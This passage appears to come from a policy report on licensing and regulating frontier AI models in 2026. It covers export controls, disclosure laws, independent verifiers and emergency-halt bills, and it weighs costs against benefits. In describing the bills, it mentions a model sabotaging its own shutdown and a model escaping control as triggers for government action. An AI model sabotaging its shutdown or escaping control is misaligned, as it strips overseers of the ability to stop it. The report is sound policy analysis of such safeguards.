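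Large developers may come to like the arrangement. The executive order tells agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other outside group. Just Security's article on chokepoints argues that leading companies could use the arrangement to present themselves as the government's trusted partners and shut out smaller competitors. Both leading companies have publicly objected to parts of the process, so regulatory capture is more of a future risk than a problem in 2026.

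The Atlantic Council proposes three remedies:

1. The Commerce Department would publish its criteria for restricting a model, and Congress would put them into law.
2. CAISI would evaluate models, and the export control bureau could impose a restriction only after a written CAISI finding.
3. An emergency order would require written evidence of broad, ongoing harm, which would reach Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

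The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted 19 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because "broad, ongoing harm" is a demanding standard and the government has not publicly claimed that anyone used the Amazon technique to cause harm. That standard might be too demanding for a model that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone misused it.

### Whether export law covers a model used online

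The letter of 12 June was an "is informed" notice, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has used such notices fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never before applied export controls to the use of an AI model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order was broader than the rule it cited. The rule concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Lutnick also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits the order more closely.

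A more basic question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner gets an answer from Fable 5. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But a user of Fable 5 never sees its parameters or code. Commerce accepted in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

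Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay questions whether this is enough. The regulations exempt the version of a program that computers run from the rule on releases to foreigners, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Under another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, individual answers are controlled technology if they contain information needed to make controlled goods. That theory could cover particular dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model.

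The government's position is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the parameters, because the parameters are the technology itself. It is weakest for ordinary customers, who made up nearly all the people the order affected.

No court had ruled on these questions when the controls ended. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave a judge with little to decide. The government can therefore still threaten to use the same doubtful legal theory. A future order could also be easier to follow, because Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality, so Americans might keep access to a model while everyone else loses it.

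### What a lawful licence would need

The events of 2026 suggest that a lawful and workable licence needs authority from Congress, clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review. Authority comes first because, as Just Security's article on chokepoints argues, courts would quickly block a compulsory permit with no plausible basis in statute. The Atlantic Council wants public criteria and a way to appeal, and the Center for American Progress wants judicial review of any restriction. Prompt decisions matter because an open-ended delay has the same effect as a refusal but gives the developer no decision to challenge.

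Mark and Scher think licences covering models face relatively limited constitutional objections about fair procedure. But they want regulators to define what right a developer has to build a model, and when that right begins.

They see more difficulty in controlling research. The First Amendment clearly protects research papers, although whether it protects software or the development of a language model is unsettled. A law that made some AI research secret, as the Atomic Energy Act did for nuclear research, might require officials to forbid publication in advance, which American courts very rarely allow.

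The 2026 arrangements meet one of the four conditions reasonably well. Officials decided on both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within three weeks, faster than almost any licensing agency. But they were not required to act that quickly, and the order sets no limit on how long a model can be available only to trusted partners.

The other three conditions are missing. Congress has not authorised a licence to release AI models, and the president's order disclaims one. The threshold for a covered model is classified. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, and a developer that merely agreed to a request has no formal decision to appeal. A statute could meet all three conditions, and several bills in Congress would be steps towards that. Until one passes, developers must rely mainly on their relationship with whichever administration is in office for protection.

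## How licensing compares with less restrictive safeguards

A licence fails the necessity test if a milder measure would protect the public just as well. By December 2026, milder measures were either in force or drafted in detail. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk. The most detailed AI safety bill in Congress would let officials halt a dangerous model, but developers would not need permission to train or release models.

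### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, while Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

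The EU's AI Act requires more. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and summarise its training data. If the model poses a systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer doesn't need permission to start selling a model in Europe, but the European Commission can require the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

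Disclosure helps only if somebody acts on the information. A state can punish a company for breaking its published framework, but the company largely decides how strict that framework is. A disclosure rule also cannot stop a first release. However, disclosure costs little, and a licensing office would need the same information before it could decide anything.

### Independent verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. The government would license outside verifiers to judge whether the frameworks are good enough, but would not license the models themselves.

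Duties increase with the size of the company:

| Developer | Test over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit |
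| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also retain a licensed verifier |

The verifier would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any faults, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan is enough. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can yet calculate that reliably, so verifiers could reach different verdicts on the same model.

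The thresholds leave two gaps. Officials could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less. The size test requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that sold nothing until it had built superintelligence would not count as large while building it, however much it spent. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would avoid the second gap by covering developers that train models above 10^25 operations and have either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending.

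Support for outside checks is broad. CBS News reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory independent audits (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a law.

Dean Ball prefers competing private bodies to a single licensing body. If one office decides for the whole industry, he argues, no rival body can correct its mistakes by doing better, and an administration that captures it gains power over every developer. In a 2025 proposal, Ball suggested that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who choose to join, in return for some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

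The government's conduct in 2026 makes the worry about political power hard to dismiss. But if developers choose their verifiers, the most lenient verifier may win the most business. Anthropic's framework suggests that the government rate verifiers and assign the best ones at random. The *FRONTIER Act* would instead revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the fault. The Act would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct, so losing the licence would be almost the only penalty for carelessness. Because the government issues those licences, an administration could still put pressure on verifiers, though less directly than on a developer awaiting its own licence.

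### An industry-funded regulator

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. The body would define frontier models by their scores on a changing set of benchmarks, and developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

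That last step would turn the scheme into a licence to release. It is less restrictive than government licensing only while it remains voluntary, or if an industry body would refuse fewer models than a government one. Supporters often describe it as an alternative to licensing. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed licensing, thought it better than direct government regulation.

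FINRA's record suggests that a licensing body might refuse too few licences. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", FINRA labelled none. SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, thought at least 13 deserved the label. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has complained that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay fines than to comply.

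Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding with the system in which companies paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose using only money from outside the industry to write the safety standards, and spending the companies' money on shared testing equipment. They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A government licensing office with the same access would also be a target.

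### The power to halt a model

Developers disagree about whether an evaluator's findings should be grounds for stopping a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block deployment, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency to have that power from its first day.

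The main proposals in Congress differ in what lets officials act, who decides, and when a court can intervene:

| Proposal | Trigger | Decision-maker | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FRONTIER Act* | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce Secretary | Generally only after a final order, which may follow up to 45 days of provisional restrictions |
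| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of the same size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Before a suspension |
| *AI Kill Switch Act* | A serious incident that has already happened | Homeland Security Secretary | Appeal within 60 days, while the order stays in force |
| *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | New cabinet-level agency | None in the sponsors' summary |

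The *FRONTIER Act* would let the Commerce Secretary restrict training and internal use as well as release. The Secretary would normally have to give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger left no time. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill is the only means by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

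These rules would improve on the Fable 5 letter, which came without an explanation or a stated route of appeal. But the whole 19-day shutdown could have happened under a provisional order, before the courts could review anything but a constitutional claim. An official could also avoid the act by giving another reason, such as the risk of exporting technology to an adversary.

Anthropic's draft gives judges a larger role. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that the Commerce Department could not suspend a model itself but could ask a federal court to do so. That protects developers from a hostile administration but makes suspension somewhat slower. Anthropic's framework would limit the delay by allowing temporary restrictions that lapse unless a court upholds them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft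 "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the *FRONTIER Act*.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another bipartisan House bill, would require companies to be able to shut down models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the companies earned at least $500 million from those models in the previous year. Homeland Security could order a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, from slowing a model down to switching it off. Incidents include an unintended action that kills at least ten people and a model sabotaging its own shutdown. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began in such a test with an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not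 have covered it.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would impose much stronger control. It would pause advanced AI development until a new agency had rules and a process for reviewing models, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could face 20 years in prison. The definition of superintelligence is a serious problem because it covers systems that match people's abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Read literally, it may already include the best public models of 2026. Courts could not convict anyone fairly without a clearer definition.

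Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for renewable federal charters is the proposal before Congress that most resembles ordinary licensing. Companies would need a new charter every ten years, and the largest would need Congress's approval. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release.

None of these bills had become law by December 2026. Democrats will control both houses from January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what form AI legislation will take.

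### Criticism of the bills

Mother Jones (2026) objects that Anthropic's threshold is too high, because a model expected to kill a few people would fall below it, and that the draft leaves out harms such as fraud. A high threshold is easier to defend for a power as drastic as suspending a model. Police, consumer regulators and courts can deal with fraud without switching off a model that millions of people use.

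The objection to the word "imminent" is more serious. Suppose a verifier finds that a model would help novices make a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of anyone planning to try. If officials have to wait for a plot, they may discover one only when people fall ill. Fathom supports the *FRONTIER Act* but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weak safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

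The bill's wording may be broader than its critics think. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. A dangerous model arguably presents such a risk already, even with no known attacker. On that reading, officials could act early, but the word "imminent" would barely limit them. Congress would do better to choose between the readings itself than to leave the choice to the first official who uses the power.

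On 19 November, Trahan proposed revisions that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. This is a milder step than suspension, so it needs less proof of danger. The full text is not public.

Industry critics worry more about overlapping rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the trade group CCIA that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the group's assumptions. The original *FRONTIER Act* would have overridden state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but Trahan's revisions would leave stricter state laws in place. Companies would then face more paperwork, but the public would keep some protection if federal officials failed to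 enforce their own rules.

### What a licence would add

Licensing differs from a power to halt a model mainly in that developers cannot release the model until officials approve it. It therefore adds protection when officials have not noticed a danger or have not had time to prove it.

Licensing adds little protection for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because officials can have the model switched off within hours, as they did with Fable 5. It adds more for an open-weight model. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, a developer can publish its report on a new model on the day of release. A very large developer will already have a verifier watching, but a smaller one may not. Officials could then learn about a dangerous open-weight model only after thousands of people had downloaded it.

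A rule narrower than licensing could provide most of the same protection. Congress could require 30 days' notice before anyone publishes the parameters of a frontier model, and let officials halt publication if testing finds a specific danger. A licence would still do more if testers needed longer than 30 days, or if it required the developer to prove the model safe. That extra protection would justify licensing only if officials would often fail to finish testing within 30 days.

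A licence to train would add some protection against theft and accidents inside the laboratory. But the *FRONTIER Act*'s emergency power already covers internal use, and a security standard could apply to every large developer without requiring a permit for each training run. A state monopoly would also end domestic racing and perhaps protect better against spies. Its supporters need to explain why binding safety and security standards for several companies would not achieve most of that.

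Lawsuits would complement these measures, but could not replace them for disasters that cost more than a company's assets. Draft versions of a revived Senate bill would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing would not work. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they also argue that non-proliferation makes society more fragile. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to guide policy. Given this uncertainty, they prefer measures that would help whichever forecast turns out to be right.

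"AI as Normal Technology" argues for resilience over non-proliferation, which restricts who can build or obtain powerful models. Resilience includes better incident reporting and stronger public institutions as well as technical defences. The paper argues that non-proliferation makes society depend on a few models and gives false comfort, because a single leak can undo it. It recommends putting most defences against misuse outside the model. For example, an email provider can see that a stranger has sent the same message to 10,000 people, but the chatbot that wrote the message cannot.

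In cybersecurity, events have supported them. Kahn's newsletter links to a report that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself against an autonomous attack because the guardrails on American models had obstructed its efforts. Early access for defenders addresses this problem directly by giving the strongest model to the people who maintain important software, so that they can repair it before others can attack.

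Defenders also need enough staff to use what the models find. Anthropic's framework calls for public agencies to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as they do now, each within seven days. It also recommends that the government send engineers to water companies, hospitals and other operators that cannot defend themselves. For biology, it recommends compulsory screening of DNA orders, early-warning systems for new pathogens, and stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers. Many of these biological measures would also help in a natural epidemic, so the money would not be wasted if AI never helped anyone make a pathogen.

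Screening needs constant maintenance, however. In 2025 Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise the genes for them. Once its makers had updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one order to get through.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some attacks spread faster than anyone can respond. Anthropic's framework notes that a released pathogen multiplies and evolves without further help from the attacker. Suppose infections double every four days and a vaccine takes 100 days to develop, an ambitious target that governments and vaccine developers have adopted. In that time one infection could become

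2^(100/4) = 2^25 ≈ 34 million

if nothing slowed the spread. The attacker has to succeed once, while the defenders have to reach most of the population.

But resilience could greatly slow the spread. If respirators, cleaner air and early detection lengthened the doubling time to eight days, one infection would become about 5,800 after 100 days. Those measures would have to be ready at the start, and most are not. The reply therefore justifies controlling the most dangerous biological capabilities before release, at least until better defences exist. It is much weaker for hacking, because a defender can fix a flaw for everyone by distributing one update.

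### How many deaths licensing could prevent

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey allows a rough calculation. The median expert thought the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best virologists on a difficult test. The expected number of extra deaths is at least

(0.015 − 0.003) × 100,000 = 1,200 a year

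Other safeguards would prevent many of these deaths, so licensing should not be credited with preventing all of them. The experts also considered a different capability, AI that let half of all non-experts make influenza, and thought that DNA screening and safeguards on models would cut the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent. That removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or 89 per cent. If the same safeguards prevented the same share of the 1,200 deaths, about 130 a year would remain. Licensing could prevent at most those 130, and in practice it would prevent fewer.

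This comparison understates the benefit of licensing in one respect. The survey's safeguards included keeping frontier models closed, which a licence could require. As an illustration, if half of the safeguards' benefit came from keeping models closed, the milder measures alone would leave about 660 deaths a year for licensing to prevent.

These numbers also assume that the experts' higher estimate is right. Someone who gives it only a 10 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise expects no increase in risk, should divide every figure by ten:

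| Probability that the higher estimate is right | Extra deaths a year without safeguards | Left after all the safeguards | Left after the milder safeguards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,200 | 130 | 660 |
| 50% | 600 | 60 | 330 |
| 10% | 120 | 13 | 66 |

American regulators typically value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that value, licensing would be worth at most about $170 million a year if 13 deaths were left to prevent, and $8.6 billion if 660 were. If licensing cost $5 billion a year in delayed products and lost competition, it would fail the balancing step in every case in the table except the one with 660 deaths.

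The calculation leaves out factors that could raise or lower the result. An epidemic that passes 100,000 deaths might kill millions, and an average toll of five million would multiply every figure by 50. Even the smallest would then be more than $8 billion a year. The calculation also excludes cyberattacks, accidents and loss of control over AI, as well as the chance that a government will abuse its power over developers or that a delayed model would have saved lives. It uses medians, which don't reflect how high some experts think the risk is, and those experts' forecasts would weigh heavily in any estimate of expected deaths. However, later forecasters did not raise their estimates after AI reached the capability in question, which suggests that 1.5 per cent was too high.

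So the calculation cannot reliably estimate the benefit of licensing. It does show that the benefit depends as much on how well DNA screening and model safeguards work as on how dangerous AI becomes, so a government that has not tried the milder measures does not know how much licensing would add.

### Rules that depend on measured capability

Officials who distrust forecasts can write rules that take effect only when tests find a dangerous capability. The leading developers already make such commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic training make biological weapons. The Active Site trial, which included that model, later found no large benefit to novices. The precaution may have been unnecessary, but it was mostly filters and better security, which a company can loosen.

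Congress could make such commitments binding, so that companies could not drop them under pressure from competitors. It would then have to decide what counts as crossing the threshold, and this matters more than it may seem. In the Active Site trial, novices with AI completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as those without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Compare two possible rules:

- Restrict a model if a trial shows that it helps novices. The result would not trigger this rule, because the interval includes no effect.
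- Restrict a model unless a trial rules out a doubling of novices' success. The result would trigger this rule, because the interval extends above 2.

The same evidence leads to opposite decisions because the two rules put the burden of proof on different sides. The first rule is also easy to satisfy by running a small trial. Active Site's trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a model that dangerous could pass a trial of that size about two times in three. A sensible law would set a minimum trial size. It might apply the second rule to models whose parameters the developer plans to publish, and the first to models the developer can withdraw.

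An expiry date limits the cost of a mistaken restriction. Suppose a restriction costs $5 billion a year, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the forecast behind it is wrong. Over ten years, a permanent restriction would waste an expected $45 billion. If the restriction expired after one year and a good trial had exposed the error by then, the expected waste would be $4.5 billion. Governments often renew temporary powers out of habit, so the law should require new evidence for each renewal, as the *FRONTIER Act* does for emergency orders.

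Publishing a model's parameters cannot be undone, which favours a temporary hold even when the evidence of danger is moderate, since officials can lift the hold later. The difficulty of reversal also counts against a state monopoly. If the government merged the leading companies and later found that the forecasts had been wrong, it could not easily restore their teams, investors and rivalry.

Greater confidence in the forecasts would therefore justify adding stronger measures one at a time. Disclosure, outside checks and resilience are worth having even if the forecasts are mostly wrong. A moderate chance that they are right justifies compulsory safeguards, notice before publication and a power to halt. Licensing the release of open-weight models would need either greater confidence or a trial showing that the milder measures have failed. Licensing all frontier training would need evidence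 that serious harm can start before release and that security standards cannot prevent it.

### The safeguards compared

The table applies the three steps of the proportionality test to each safeguard. "Cost" means whatever the final step weighs against the safeguard's benefit.

| Safeguard | Suitability | Necessity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Reveals problems but cannot stop a release | Little that is milder would provide the information | Low |
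| Independent verifiers | Good if they have full access and developers cannot choose lenient ones | Adds a check on companies' own claims | Moderate, and higher for small firms |
| Industry-funded regulator | Expert and well funded, but likely to be lenient | Little need for it if verifiers are independent | Moderate, with a high risk of capture |
| Liability | Good for harms a company can pay for, poor for catastrophes | Complements the other measures | Low until harm occurs |
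| Resilience | Strong against hacking, slower against pathogens | Needed even with a licence, because models leak and other countries build them | High public spending, but useful without AI |
| Power to halt a model | Strong for hosted models, useless once parameters are public | Adds what disclosure lacks | Low if rarely used, with some risk of abuse |
| Notice before publishing parameters | Good if testers can find the danger in time | Closes the main gap in a power to halt | A short delay for open-weight developers |
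| Licence to release | Good for open-weight models within one country, if the tests work | Plausible for open-weight models, doubtful for hosted ones | High: delay, favouritism and protection for incumbents |
| Licence to train | Covers theft and internal use, but cheaper training erodes it | Unproven while security standards remain untried | Very high: restricts research on the basis of forecasts |
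| State monopoly | Ends domestic racing, but not foreign racing or the project's own mistakes | Not shown, because binding rules for several firms might do as well | Highest: concentrated power that is hard to undo |
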